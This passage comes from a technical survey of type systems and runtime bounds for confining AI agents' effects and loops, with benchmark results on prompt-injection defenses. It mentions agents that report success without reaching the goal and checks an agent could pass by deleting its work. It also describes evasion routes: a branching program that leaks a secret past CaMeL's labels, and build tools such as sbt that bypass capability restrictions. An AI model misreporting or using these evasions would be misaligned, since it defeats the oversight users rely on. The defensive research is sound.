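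Now the solver can find a counterexample, such as a file `notes.txt` that the plan would delete, and the runtime rejects the plan. Meijer writes a frame condition only for the deletion tool, stating that it leaves alone all files that don't match the pattern. This condition is needed to prove that a careful plan is correct, but the task also needs its own frame condition. Without one, the shortcut would still pass, because deleting `*.txt` removes both files and leaves all non-matching files alone.

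Termination is a side issue in this proposal. Each step in Meijer's JSON format names the next step, so a plan could loop if a step named an earlier one. A checker can easily find such loops, and his examples contain none.

In a later talk, *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) replaces JSON with rules of the form "if these facts hold, then this fact holds", known as Horn clauses. A customer once persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to sell a car for $1. In Meijer's version, the agent writes a plan that defines a set of possible deals, and the company's rules define the set of allowed deals, none of them below a minimum price. The plan may run only if

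$$\text{deals in the plan} \subseteq \text{allowed deals}$$

The solver looks for a deal that is in the first set but not the second. If it finds one, the agent has to write a new plan, which takes little effort.

Meijer argues that this arrangement works because checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, as with a Sudoku solution. That holds if the model supplies the proof. When the runtime instead uses an SMT solver to look for a counterexample, it has to do the hard search itself, and for some formulas the solver times out or returns "unknown". The runtime then has to reject the plan to be safe. Keeping loops and complicated arithmetic out of plans makes these inconclusive results less likely.

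In a third version, the model supplies the proof itself. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), an article based on another of Meijer's talks, represents plans as data in the proof assistant Lean. A plan either ends with an answer, reads a file and continues in a way that depends on the contents, or deletes a file and continues. The model must prove that its plan never deletes anything. When the plan reads a file, the proof must hold whatever the file contains, so an attacker who controls the file can't make an approved plan delete anything.

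In Lean, the type for such plans also ensures that they end, because every path through a plan must be finite. Task B therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts, as in any total language. The number of steps can still depend on the data. For example, a plan could read a number from one file and then open that many others.

Even with the proof about deletion, the plan may read files that it shouldn't, and the interpreter may have bugs. The 13 errors that Cai and colleagues found show that the proof checker needs scrutiny too.

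Meijer acknowledged in *Guardians of the Agents* that nobody had formally measured how writing a structured plan first affects an agent's success at its tasks. Researchers have since built an open-source implementation of the proposal. According to clauz3's *Guardians Synergies*, it checks data flows, conditions on each tool, and rules about the order of tool calls, such as requiring approval before a transfer.

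The clauz3 project instead lets the agent write ordinary Python and analyzes each program without running it. It reduces the program to an unordered set of effects. It can then prove that all emails go to permitted addresses, but it can't yet express that one effect must come before another. It also can't detect that an email to a permitted address contains the user's private mail. Its developers regard the order of effects as the clearest advantage of Meijer's structured plans, and they note that even bounded loops make order harder to check.

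## Languages that restrict an agent's effects but not its recursion

λ-Tool and SPA limit an agent's loops as well as its effects. Other researchers restrict only the effects and let agents write full Scala, full Haskell or an untyped lambda calculus, all of which have general recursion. In such a language, an agent could write task C, the search for a page that may not exist, with an ordinary `while` loop. The language would ensure that every request goes to a permitted website, but the search could still run forever.

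### Capabilities in Scala types

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, TACIT, a server that runs Scala programs for an agent. To open a file or contact a website, a program needs a capability, which is an ordinary program value that permits the effect and that the program can't create for itself. The function `requestNetwork`, for example, takes a list of permitted hosts and supplies a capability for those hosts to one block of code.

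Older capability languages rely on run-time checks alone. The capture checker, an experimental feature of Scala 3, also records in each function's type which capabilities the function can use. If `f` is a capability for a file, a function that takes a string and writes it to that file has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means that the function returns no useful value. The part in braces is the capture set. A function with an empty capture set is called pure, and its type has a plain arrow, as in `String -> Int`.

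TACIT uses pure functions to protect secrets. When a program reads a file from a protected folder, it gets the contents inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's program can work on the contents only through the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions and wraps the result again:

```scala
class Classified[T]:
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]

contract.map(text => text.length)   // accepted
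contract.map(text => f.write(text)) // rejected: captures f

def spin(n: Int): Int = spin(n)
contract.map(text => spin(0))       // accepted, never returns
```

The compiler rejects the second call because the function inside it captures `f`. It accepts the last call because "pure" means only that a function has no side effects, not that it halts.

The checker also prevents a program from keeping a capability for too long. If a block of code with access to a folder returns a function that reads the folder later, that function's type must mention the folder's capability. The capability doesn't exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program.

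For tasks that a fixed function can't do, such as summarizing a secret contract, TACIT lets the program send classified text to a second language model that runs locally and that the user trusts. The answer comes back inside the `Classified` wrapper. If the program prints it, the user sees the text on a separate channel, and the agent sees only `Classified(****)`.

### Safe mode and what the user must trust

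Full Scala has features that would let a program hide a capability from the checker. A type cast, for example, could relabel a function that writes to a file as a pure one. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in safe mode, which imposes six restrictions:

1. The program may not use unchecked type casts or pattern matches.
2. It may not use the capture checker's own module of unsafe features.
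3. It may not use annotations that turn off the compiler's checks.
4. It may not use reflection, which looks up parts of a program by name while it runs.
5. The compiler must have capture checking switched on, including for changes to memory, and must not treat the empty value `null` as a member of every type.
6. The program may use global objects and functions only if their own code is safe.

None of these restricts loops or recursion.

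A pure function can also fail with an exception, and the error message could contain the secret. TACIT's runtime catches exceptions and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap as classified. Banning exceptions would be impractical, since even division by zero raises one.

The user has to trust the compiler, the runtime, the local model and the roughly 1,000-line library that provides the capabilities, but not the cloud model that writes the programs. Odersky and colleagues assume that the cloud model may be working for an attacker. Machine-checked proofs cover the type system underlying capture checking, but nobody has yet proved all the guarantees claimed for safe mode. TACIT also isn't designed to stop leaks through a program's timing or whether it halts.

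External programs are a larger gap. A developer can allow the agent to run certain commands, and the types don't restrict what those commands do. Odersky and colleagues give sbt, a build tool for Scala, as an example of a safe command. But sbt runs whatever code a project's build files contain, so an agent that can edit those files could use it to bypass every restriction above. Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical.

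### How TACIT performed

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets such as access keys. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone with authority. They ran these 131 trials twice on each model, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text. They counted a trial as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

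With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11, including 8 of the 11 direct requests. The wrapper did not make the ordinary tasks harder. Sonnet completed 99.2% of them with it and 83.3% without it, and MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet scored lower without the wrapper partly because it ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

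They also ran the standard AgentDojo benchmark with two other models, and it counted one of 1,926 injections as a success. In that case, the attacker had planted praise for a different hotel in some reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user. This was hardly a security failure, but the benchmark counts any mention of the attacker's hotel as a success.

On two benchmarks without attacks, agents performed about as well or slightly better when they wrote typed Scala than when they made ordinary tool calls. In simulated customer service (τ²-bench), three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala. In repairing real software (SWE-bench Lite), the one model tested solved 41.7% of the problems with Scala and 43.3% with tool calls. In the customer service test, the compiler rejected at most 8% of the programs, usually only once.

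These agents could use recursion throughout. CaMeL, an earlier defense by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, also tracks data flows, but its agents write in a subset of Python in which they can't define functions. Odersky and colleagues argue that lifting this ban while still checking whole programs in advance would require a checker to work out which functions can be called where. That analysis takes exponential time in the worst case. Scala avoids it without banning function definitions, because each function's type records what the function captures, so the compiler can check functions one at a time.

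On the AgentDojo benchmark with o4-mini, CaMeL completed more tasks than TACIT in all four areas. In office work, CaMeL completed 81.4% of tasks and TACIT completed 52.9%.

### Effect types in Haskell

Zhou and colleagues get a similar result from Haskell, which has long recorded effects in types. A Haskell program of type `Int` can only compute an integer. If any part of it reads a file or contacts a server, the whole program's type begins with `IO`. A developer who wants a calculator can therefore ask the agent for a program of type `Int`, and the compiler will reject one that deletes files before returning the answer. The compiler will still accept a program that loops forever, because that program can also have type `Int`.

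Most agents need some effects, so the developer defines a narrower type than `IO`. Recall the agent that must compile a bibliography from DBLP records and could bypass the developer's safe function by writing to the file directly. In the Haskell version, the developer provides three functions, which look roughly like this:

```haskell
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
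appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

A `DOI` identifies a paper, and `BibIO` is the type of programs whose only effects come from these functions. The agent's program must have type `BibIO ()`, where the empty brackets mean that it returns no data. Two features of Haskell then enforce the rule:

- The standard function for writing files has type `IO`, so the compiler rejects any program that uses it where `BibIO` is required.
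- The library hides the operation that creates a `Trusted` value, so the agent can get one only by fetching a record from DBLP.

Within these limits the agent can sort, filter and compare records as it likes. The types don't check whether a paper is relevant.

In a test on 100 computer science topics, agents using this library produced 925 citations, none with a wrong author, year or DOI. An agent with a web search tool produced 1,002 citations, of which 19 had such an error. The second agent wrote out its citations itself, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the types from that of having a function that fetches records. An agent with the same functions but no type checker would have been a better baseline.

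#### Sub-agents

A program can also call a function named `agent`, which asks a language model for another program and runs it. This is how an agent in ELBA, Zhou and colleagues' system, looks at intermediate results. It might fetch one record and then call `agent` with the record in the prompt, so the model can decide whether to refine the search. The call sits inside a `BibIO` program, so the new program must have type `BibIO` too. A parent can give a sub-agent a stricter type, for example one with no effects, but not a looser one.

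Zhou and colleagues prove that this holds in general. They describe a program's behavior by its traces, the sequences of tool calls with visible side effects that it can make. Suppose that a language guarantees some property $P$ for every program of type $t$:

$$\vdash e : t \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{traces}(e))$$

Then the same guarantee holds when the programs may call `agent`. The proof gives each call a number $n$, the depth to which its sub-agents may nest, and replaces the calls with ordinary functions:

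1. At depth 0, the function returns "no result".
2. At depth $n+1$, it gets a program from the model and checks its type. If the check fails, it returns "no result".
3. If the check succeeds, it replaces any `agent` calls inside the new program with the functions already defined for smaller depths, and runs it.

The result is an ordinary program with the same type and the same traces, so $P$ holds. The depth limit makes the induction work but doesn't guarantee that programs halt. The language may have general recursion, so a single program can run forever.

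In their conclusion, Zhou and colleagues name termination among the guarantees that richer type systems could add. Their proof would have to change first, because it assumes that the language can run its own programs from their source code, and by the diagonal argument no total language can do that for all its functions on numbers. The depth numbers might provide a way around this, since agents at depth $n+1$ could use a larger total language that contains an evaluator for the language at depth $n$, as in the hierarchy that McBride described.

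### A worst-case test of injections

AgentDojo's office messaging tasks pair 21 user requests with 5 injections, which gives 105 combinations. Zhou and colleagues tried four of the newest models, and all four resisted the injections in all 105 combinations even with no policy in force, so the ordinary benchmark couldn't show whether the policies worked.

They therefore simulated an attacker who always succeeds in fooling the model. Whenever a sub-agent received data that contained an injection, they deleted its real task and gave it the injected text as its instructions. They ran the 105 combinations seven times for each model, with these results out of 735:

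| Model | Injections resisted, no policy | Injections resisted, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The benchmark wrongly counts any visit to a certain web address as a successful attack. Zhou and colleagues checked the 29 affected runs by hand and found them harmless.

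With the policy, every injection failed, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. The policy caused this drop, not a restriction on recursion. In both versions, the agents wrote Haskell with full recursion and could start sub-agents. The versions differed only in their messaging functions, which had type `IO` in one and used the LIO library in the other.

LIO gives every running computation a label that records where its data came from. When an agent reads a web page, its label changes and it can no longer do anything that the page's author isn't allowed to do. This stops a malicious page from sending messages through the agent, but it can also stop the agent from reading a harmless page and telling a colleague about it. LIO checks these labels while the program runs, so static types alone don't enforce this policy.

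A terminating language with the same policy would block the same tasks, but organizing the agent differently does affect how many it completes. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 of the 21 tasks under its own policies, depending on the model, compared with 8 to 10 for ELBA. CaMeL's model writes the whole program before reading any data, while ELBA's agents can read something and then decide what to do. The extra model calls made ELBA about three times as slow.

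### Labels without types

A language can protect secrets without static types. *The LLMbda Calculus*, by Zac Garby, Andrew Gordon and David Sands, describes LLMbda, an untyped lambda calculus with commands for exchanging messages with a language model. Because it has no types, programs can use the Y combinator for recursion. One example program repeatedly prompts a model for code until the reply has no syntax errors or the program reaches a maximum number of attempts.

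LLMbda labels values for secrecy and trust much as SPA does, but it tracks the labels while the program runs. The hard part is to track what a program reveals through its choices. Suppose a bank balance is secret and an attacker gets an agent to run this program:

```python
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > 100_000:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("attacker@example.com", "yes")
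```

The email goes out exactly when the balance is above 100,000. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes secret and the program skips the second branch, so `rich` keeps its public label and CaMeL allows the email.

LLMbda prevents a program from leaking a secret through its choice of branch. It stops the program when a branch that depends on a secret tries to change something public. Variables in LLMbda never change, so the rule applies only to the running conversation with the model. Stopping can still reveal one bit about the secret, as in other systems that don't guard against leaks through halting.

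The main theorem is a version of noninterference for programs that call a language model. Since the model's answers are random, the theorem compares probabilities. Take two starting points that differ only in data an observer isn't allowed to see, and let $\mu(q)$ and $\nu(q)$ be the probabilities that the observer sees outcome $q$ in each case. They may add up to less than 1, because a run may go on forever or a label check may stop it. The theorem states that there is a single function $\omega$ with

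$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q), \qquad \nu(q) \le \omega(q), \qquad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1$$

Suppose a program prints "yes" half the time for one secret and "no" half the time for another, and otherwise runs forever. The theorem allows this, since $\omega$ can give each answer a probability of 0.5. If each answer came up 60% of the time, $\omega$ would have to add up to at least 1.2, so no LLMbda program can behave that way. The theorem doesn't assume termination, but if every run finishes, $\mu$ and $\nu$ both add up to 1 and must both equal $\omega$, so the observer learns nothing from the outcome.

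The result covers every LLMbda program, including code that the model writes during the run. Garby, Gordon and Sands checked the proof in Lean and also wrote the interpreter in it. LLMbda allows unrestricted recursion, but functions that Lean can reason about have to halt, so the interpreter takes a limit on its recursion, called fuel. Under the correctness theorem, a run counts as finished if *some* amount of fuel is enough.

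#### The Randori agent

Labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted can make an agent unusable, because everything a program does after reading untrusted data may count as untrusted. The retry loop in Garby, Gordon and Sands's agent, Randori, has this problem because an error message from a failed attempt can contain untrusted text. Randori therefore writes and corrects its program in a simulated world with trusted data before running the finished program in the real one.

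Some tasks still need untrusted data. To pay a bill, for example, the agent must read the amount from a file that anyone could have written. LLMbda has an `endorse` command that relabels untrusted data as trusted, and Randori's model may use it when writing the program, before seeing any real data. A second theorem shows that endorsing data this way can't expose secrets.

Garby, Gordon and Sands ran Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent had endorsed the new contents. The same attack failed when the agent wasn't allowed to endorse anything. Any method based on where data comes from has this limit, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file.

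In about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, labels weren't needed because the model wrote its program before reading the injection, and the program never called the tools that the attack required. Without attacks, Randori completed between 64.6% and 75% of the tasks, depending on the model. CaMeL completed 66.7% with one model and 70.8% with another when its policies were off, and 37.5% with each when they were on.

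### Checking each action before it runs

Labels catch a violation only when the program reaches it, by which time earlier steps may have had effects. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses Scala's compiler to catch many errors before the generated code runs. A developer writes `agent[T](task)` where a program needs a value of type `T`. When the program reaches that call, a language model writes Scala code to produce the value, and the compiler checks the code as if the developer had written it there. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

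Suppose the code for task A sends 400 reminders and should then return the number sent, but its last line returns a sentence instead. A Python program might send all 400 emails before the mistake causes an error, and a second attempt would send them again. LACUNA's compiler rejects all the code before it runs, so no email goes out. This prevents only errors that the compiler can find, so if the mail server fails partway through, some reminders may be sent and others not.

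With capture checking and safe mode switched on, LACUNA also restricts effects as TACIT does. The generated code can use only the capabilities available at the `agent` call. It can contain `while` loops and recursive functions, and it can call `agent` again. Zhao and colleagues state that the type system does not limit running time or the depth of nested `agent` calls, so the runtime has to impose those limits.

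On AgentDojo, 8 of 1,898 injections succeeded. Zhao and colleagues explain that types can't stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a capability the task needs. Developers therefore have to give each call as few capabilities as possible.

LACUNA's effect on ordinary performance is less clear than Zhao and colleagues suggest. On 830 difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated programs, and the best model answered 27.1% of the questions correctly. They conclude that the checks didn't reduce accuracy, but they didn't run the same agent without them. In simulated customer service, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of the tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call these results "on par", although the 14-point difference is large. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had 89% of its programs rejected in one of the four customer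 service areas.

TACIT also used Scala and did slightly better than tool calls in two of the same areas, with different models. Scala's types therefore probably don't fully explain why LACUNA did worse. LACUNA also replaces the usual conversation history with a growing program, which may be harder for a model to follow.

### Why recursion doesn't break these guarantees

General recursion could in principle defeat a system of capabilities, just as a looping term could pass for a proof that a customer owed money. In Haskell, the compiler lets an agent use the endless expression `let x = x in x` as a `Trusted Bib` without fetching anything. But `appendToBibFile` has to evaluate the entry to write it, so the program hangs and no false citation reaches the file.

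Haskell tools must therefore examine the capabilities and trusted values they receive. Scala evaluates arguments before a call, so `null` would be more dangerous there than a loop, because a program can pass it on immediately. Safe mode's fifth restriction prevents this.

With these precautions, a language can confine an agent to certain files and websites, or ensure that it writes only data from a trusted source, without requiring programs to halt. It can also keep secrets out of public outputs, except for what leaks through a program's timing or whether it halts. LLMbda provides this last guarantee without static types, but a program that breaks a rule may stop partway through.

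None of these systems limits how many times a program can use a permitted effect. In task B, a program with the capability to make payments could make one charge or a thousand. Limiting the number of charges requires a separate mechanism, such as λ-Tool's linear types or a limit inside the payment tool.

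## Terminating programs inside an agent that keeps running

An agent can run forever even if every program it writes halts. Suppose the agent is working on task B, retrying a payment until it succeeds, in a language that allows one charge per program. It writes a program that tries the card and reports the failure. The runtime adds the report to the record, and the model writes the same program again. If the bank has cancelled the card, this can continue indefinitely, even though every program follows the language's rules. The loop is in the runtime, which the program checker never examines.

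Unbounded recursion can also return when a program starts sub-agents or when a later program runs saved code. Each route corresponds to a feature that restores loops when added to the simply typed lambda calculus.

### The outer loop as a fixpoint

Let $h$ be the record of the agent's work so far. Let *step* be the function that asks the model for a program, runs it and adds the result to the record. The outer loop is then

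$$\text{agent} = \text{fix}\,(\lambda r.\lambda h.\;\text{if done}\;h\text{ then }h\text{ else }r\,(\text{step}\;h))$$

where fix is the constant for general recursion. A terminating action language ensures that *step* returns, as long as the model and the tools do. It has no bearing on fix, which the developer wrote in ordinary Python.

The test *done* usually depends on what the model writes. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in the open-source project Bisheng that calls a model again for as long as the model's reply requests a web search. Every pass adds messages to the conversation, so each call is longer and more expensive than the last. The loop has an exit, but only the model's output can trigger it, so Hou and colleagues don't count it as a bound. Someone who controls a document the agent reads could try to keep such a loop going.

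Most agent frameworks therefore offer a cap. LangChain has `max_iterations`, and OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when an agent exceeds `max_turns`. In the calculus, a cap replaces `fix` with a version that can unfold only to a fixed depth.

### λ_A and its bounded fixpoint

Liu's $\lambda_A$ is built around this bounded version. It extends the simply typed lambda calculus with calls to models and tools, a memory, and a constant $\text{fix}_n$ for each number $n$. If $e$ has type $(\tau \to \tau) \to (\tau \to \tau)$, then $\text{fix}_n\,e$ has type $\tau \to \tau$, and it reduces like this:

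$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{fix}_0\;e\;v &\to v\\
\text{fix}_{n+1}\;e\;v &\to e\,(\text{fix}_n\;e)\;v
\end{aligned}
$$

An ordinary tool-using agent becomes a term of roughly this form:

$$\text{fix}_n\,(\lambda s.\lambda x.\;\text{case llm}\;x\text{ of }\{\text{search} \Rightarrow s\,(\text{search}\;x),\;\; \text{done} \Rightarrow x\})$$

The model reads $x$ and chooses the next action. If it picks the search tool, the agent runs the search and starts another pass on the result. If it picks *done*, the agent returns its current value. The number $n$ starts at the step limit in the agent's configuration file. When $n$ reaches 0, the agent returns its current value, whether or not that value answers the question.

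Liu proves that a bounded fixpoint ends after at most $n$ unfoldings, and the proof assistant Coq has checked the proof. Tait's theorem leads to the same conclusion that it ends, because $\text{fix}_n\,e$ behaves like $e$ applied $n$ times to the identity function:

$$\underbrace{e\,(e\,(\cdots(e}_{n}\,(\lambda x.\,x))\cdots))$$

This is a simply typed term, so it terminates if its constants do.

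#### The assumption that every call returns

The model and the tools are among those constants. Liu's Coq proof treats each as a total function, though Liu acknowledges that real services may not behave that way because of timeouts and rate limits. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies agents whose work must pass a separate check, which runs after every attempt. It proves that an agent configured with a limit of $m$ attempts makes at most $m$, again assuming that every run of the agent and of the check ends.

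A runtime can make the assumption true by putting a timeout on each call, much as Anthropic's runtime does. The payment tool's type then changes from $\text{Invoice} \to \text{Receipt}$ to $\text{Invoice} \to \text{Receipt or error}$, and an error does not show whether the payment went through.

Bhardwaj and colleagues don't apply a timeout to their checks, because an interrupted check gives no verdict, so their theorem depends on the checks ending on their own. A developer could guarantee this by writing the checks in a terminating language. That may be easier than restricting the agent, since a check usually only reads files and compares values, and a person writes it once.

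#### The bound on cost

Liu also states a bound on cost, under which an agent built with $\text{fix}_n$ costs at most $n$ times as much as its most expensive pass. This fails for an agent that calls itself more than once per pass, which the typing rule allows. Consider the body

$$e = \lambda s.\lambda x.\;s\,(s\,(\text{llm}\;x))$$

It calls the model once and then calls itself twice. If $x$ is text and the model returns text, $e$ has the type that $\text{fix}_n$ requires. Let $C(n)$ be the number of model calls that $\text{fix}_n\,e$ makes. The reduction rules give

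$$C(0) = 0, \qquad C(n+1) = 1 + 2\,C(n), \qquad\text{so}\qquad C(n) = 2^n - 1$$

With $n = 20$, the agent makes 1,048,575 model calls. At one cent each, they cost \$10,485.75, but Liu's formula gives \$0.20. The number $n$ limits how deeply the calls nest, not how many there are. The term still terminates, because it is still $e$ applied 20 times to the identity.

Liu lists termination among the machine-checked results, but not the cost bound. Liu also compared the cost formula with the number of calls five agents actually made, and all five stayed within it. One of them, a research agent allowed 20 passes of two calls each, used 15 of its 40 calls. But a developer could easily write an agent that calls itself twice, such as one that summarizes a long report by splitting the text in half and calling itself on each half.

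A linear type that lets $s$ be used at most once would restore the bound. It must allow zero uses because the branch that ends the loop doesn't use $s$. Each pass can then start at most one further pass, so there are at most $n$ passes. But the checker would also reject the agent that splits its report in half. For agents like that, it is simpler to have the runtime count model calls and stop at a limit.

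Even with linear $s$, one pass can make a very large number of model calls. $\lambda_A$ contains the simply typed calculus and therefore the Church numerals. The term $\overline{2}\;\overline{2}\;\overline{2}\;\overline{2}\;\text{llm}$ is a function that calls the model 65,536 times without using $\text{fix}_n$.

### How many agents lack a bound

Liu also used $\lambda_A$ to look for mistakes in real agents. A program translated 835 agent configuration files from GitHub into the calculus and reported an error wherever a part was missing. Liu calls the 786 files (94.1%) with at least one error "structurally incomplete".

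This figure shows very little about termination. The most common error, in 483 files, was a missing list of tools, which Liu counts as a missing way to finish. But 441 of the 835 files belong to CrewAI, a framework whose users define their tools in Python code, not in these files. Another 282 files had no instructions for the model and 51 named no model, and the code may supply those too. Liu checked 50 errors from other frameworks by hand, and in 23 of them the missing part was elsewhere in the project. Only one file in the whole survey had an error in its step limit.

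Of the 483 files, 300 use a framework that has its own way of ending the run, and another 95 set a cap. The remaining 88, about 11% of all the files in the survey, have neither, and Liu considers them at real risk of looping.

Hou and colleagues looked for the same problem in source code instead of configuration files. Their tool, IAL-Scan, builds a graph of how an agent's model calls, tools and sub-agents lead to one another, then searches it for cycles that can repeat a costly action with no effective limit. It reported 74 cycles in 6,549 repositories, and two of the researchers confirmed 68 of them by reading the code. These were in 47 repositories, or 0.7% of the total.

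The two rates are hard to compare. IAL-Scan counts a framework's default cap as a bound, and it can miss cycles, so 0.7% is a minimum. It also finds loops that could run forever, whether or not any of them has. The most common patterns were retries after an error (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14). In one assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." and tries again, with no limit on attempts.

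Few projects therefore seem to lack a bound altogether, but an existing bound may not cover every way an agent can repeat itself.

### Sub-agents called from generated code

ELBA, the Haskell system by Zhou and colleagues, lacks the usual outer loop. Its programs call sub-agents to examine intermediate results, and those sub-agents' programs may call further sub-agents.

Python's `eval` allows the same kind of loop, since it runs text as a program that can call `eval` again. The shortest loop starts with a program that only passes its own task to a sub-agent, which receives the same prompt and can write the same program. ELBA tries to prevent this by instructing the model to make some progress before delegating and not to write a program that merely forwards the whole problem, but a model may ignore these instructions.

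The depth numbers in the formal version of ELBA cut this route. An agent call at depth $n$ has the type

$$\text{agent}^{\,n}_t : \text{Definitions} \to \text{Prompt} \to \text{Option}\;t$$

Here $t$ is the type of result the caller wants, and Option allows for "no result", which is what a call at depth 0 always returns. The program a call runs may contain only agent calls of lower depth. The developer typically sets the starting depth in a configuration file. This matters because a program that could choose its sub-agents' depth could keep choosing a high one.

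In Haskell, a single program can still start sub-agents in an endless loop. In a terminating language, the depths would make the whole agent stop, as an induction on $n$ shows:

1. A call at depth 0 returns at once.
2. For a call at depth $n+1$, assume that every call at a lower depth returns. The model supplies a program, and the runtime checks it.
3. All agent calls in that program have lower depths, so they behave like tools that always return. By Tait's proof, the program halts.

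The argument also covers a sub-agent that returns a function, because the checker has accepted the program that the function comes from. This is not true of a function returned by an ordinary tool.

The proof doesn't make the agent cheap. If every program starts up to $b$ sub-agents, a call at depth $n$ can lead to

$$1 + b + b^2 + \cdots + b^{\,n-1}$$

model calls, without counting retries after a failed check. For $b = 2$ this is $2^n - 1$, the same number as in the counterexample to Liu's cost bound. With ten sub-agents per program and a depth of 5, it is 11,111.

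### Saved code

Many agents can save a script and run it in a later program. Suppose the runtime provides two tools for this, `save` and `run_saved`, and the agent writes:

```python
save("retry", """
if not pay(invoice):
    run_saved("retry")
""")
run_saved("retry")
```

Neither the program nor the saved text contains a loop or a recursive function, and a checker that knows only the types of the two tools accepts both. Together they implement task B with unlimited retries, using the same construction as Landin's knot but with a file in place of the memory cell.

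Koronkevich and Bowman's levels for memory cells suggest a remedy, and earlier research proved that similar rules ensure termination. In *An affine-intuitionistic system of types and effects* (2010), memory consists of ordered regions, and a function stored in one region may have effects only in lower ones. *On stratified regions* (2009) applies the same idea to programs that start new threads. In *An Interactive Proof of Termination for a Concurrent λ-calculus with References* (2021), the order is built up as memory grows, and a new cell's type may mention only cells that already exist.

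For saved scripts, the simplest order is the order of saving. A script may run only scripts that existed when the agent saved it, and nobody may change a script afterwards. Without the second condition, the agent could save a harmless script B, save a script A that runs B, and then replace B with a script that runs A. Checking that the replacement has the same type as the original, as Liu's runtime does for values in memory, wouldn't prevent this if the memory can hold functions. To improve a script, the agent has to save the new version under a new name.

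This ordering works only for code. An agent can also leave itself a plain-English note, such as "payment failed, try again tomorrow". Nothing executes the note, but a model that reads it the next day may write the payment program again. No checker can assign a level to such a note, so only a cap on the agent's runs or payments can limit this repetition.

### One limit for the whole run

A cap on one loop doesn't limit a loop around it. Hou and colleagues give the example of an agent that has a cap on its turns but runs inside an evaluation loop, which reruns the agent whenever its answer isn't good enough. If the cap is 50 turns, each new run gets another 50, so the total has no limit.

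Bhardwaj and colleagues bound a more complicated case. They describe a workflow as a graph of steps, in which step $v$ may make at most $m_v$ attempts. When a step uses up its attempts, the runtime can send the work back to an earlier step. For example, if an agent can't write a report because the data is incomplete, it may have to collect the data again. The earlier step and all the steps that depend on it then get all their attempts back, since otherwise they couldn't do anything.

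Giving each step its own limit on such repairs isn't enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that two steps could then go on repairing each other, because each would still see credit on its own counter. They therefore use a single limit $R$ for the whole run that no repair can reset. The total number of attempts is at most

$$(R+1)\sum_v m_v$$

Three steps with five attempts each and two repairs can make at most 45 attempts. The proof tracks a pair of numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left. An attempt lowers the number of attempts left, while a repair raises it but lowers the number of repairs left, which never rises. Turing's proof for the typed lambda calculus uses a pair that falls in the same way.

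The counter also has to survive a crash. Bhardwaj and colleagues' runtime counts repairs from a permanent log. When they kept the count in ordinary memory instead, each restart reset it to zero, so their test never finished. An agent that can schedule its own next run has the same problem if every run starts with a fresh budget.

A single counter of this kind, for instance of model calls or dollars, covers all three routes (the outer loop, sub-agents and saved code), because each has to call the model or a tool to do anything expensive or harmful. It also works when the agent's programs are in unrestricted Python, as long as the runtime can interrupt a program that loops without calling anything. Depths and ordered scripts add a guarantee about the structure of a run, but a developer who only wants the agent to stop doesn't need them.

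### What stopping is worth

An agent that stops because it reached a limit may have left its task undone, so Bhardwaj and colleagues record two outcomes. A step ends as "done" only if the separate check approved its output, and as "halted" if the attempts ran out first. The agent's own claim to have finished does not affect the outcome.

They cite work by Chen and colleagues (2026) on robots and other embodied agents, in which systems that reached their goals about equally often differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in measured success. Some agents reached the goal without recognizing it, and others reported success without reaching it.

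A separate check can also be wrong. A check that only looks for errors in a file may accept a missing file, so an agent could pass by deleting its work. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks with this kind of flaw in their own software. The repaired checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged outputs but still accepted 23.3% of outputs damaged in new ways.

When a run hits its limit, the runtime can at least make the unfinished work usable. Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of the declared budget in advance, so that an agent about to be cut off can still write a note on what it did and what remains.

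#### Choosing when to stop

A fixed number of passes is a crude limit. Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems*, object that it suits neither easy problems, which need fewer passes, nor hard ones, which may need more. They propose a test based on what the system currently believes. Let $P$ be the operation of adding a new piece of evidence and $Q$ the operation of tidying up, which merges duplicate claims and resolves contradictions. For a state of belief $\theta$, the system computes

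$$\lVert Q(P(\theta)) - P(Q(\theta))\rVert$$

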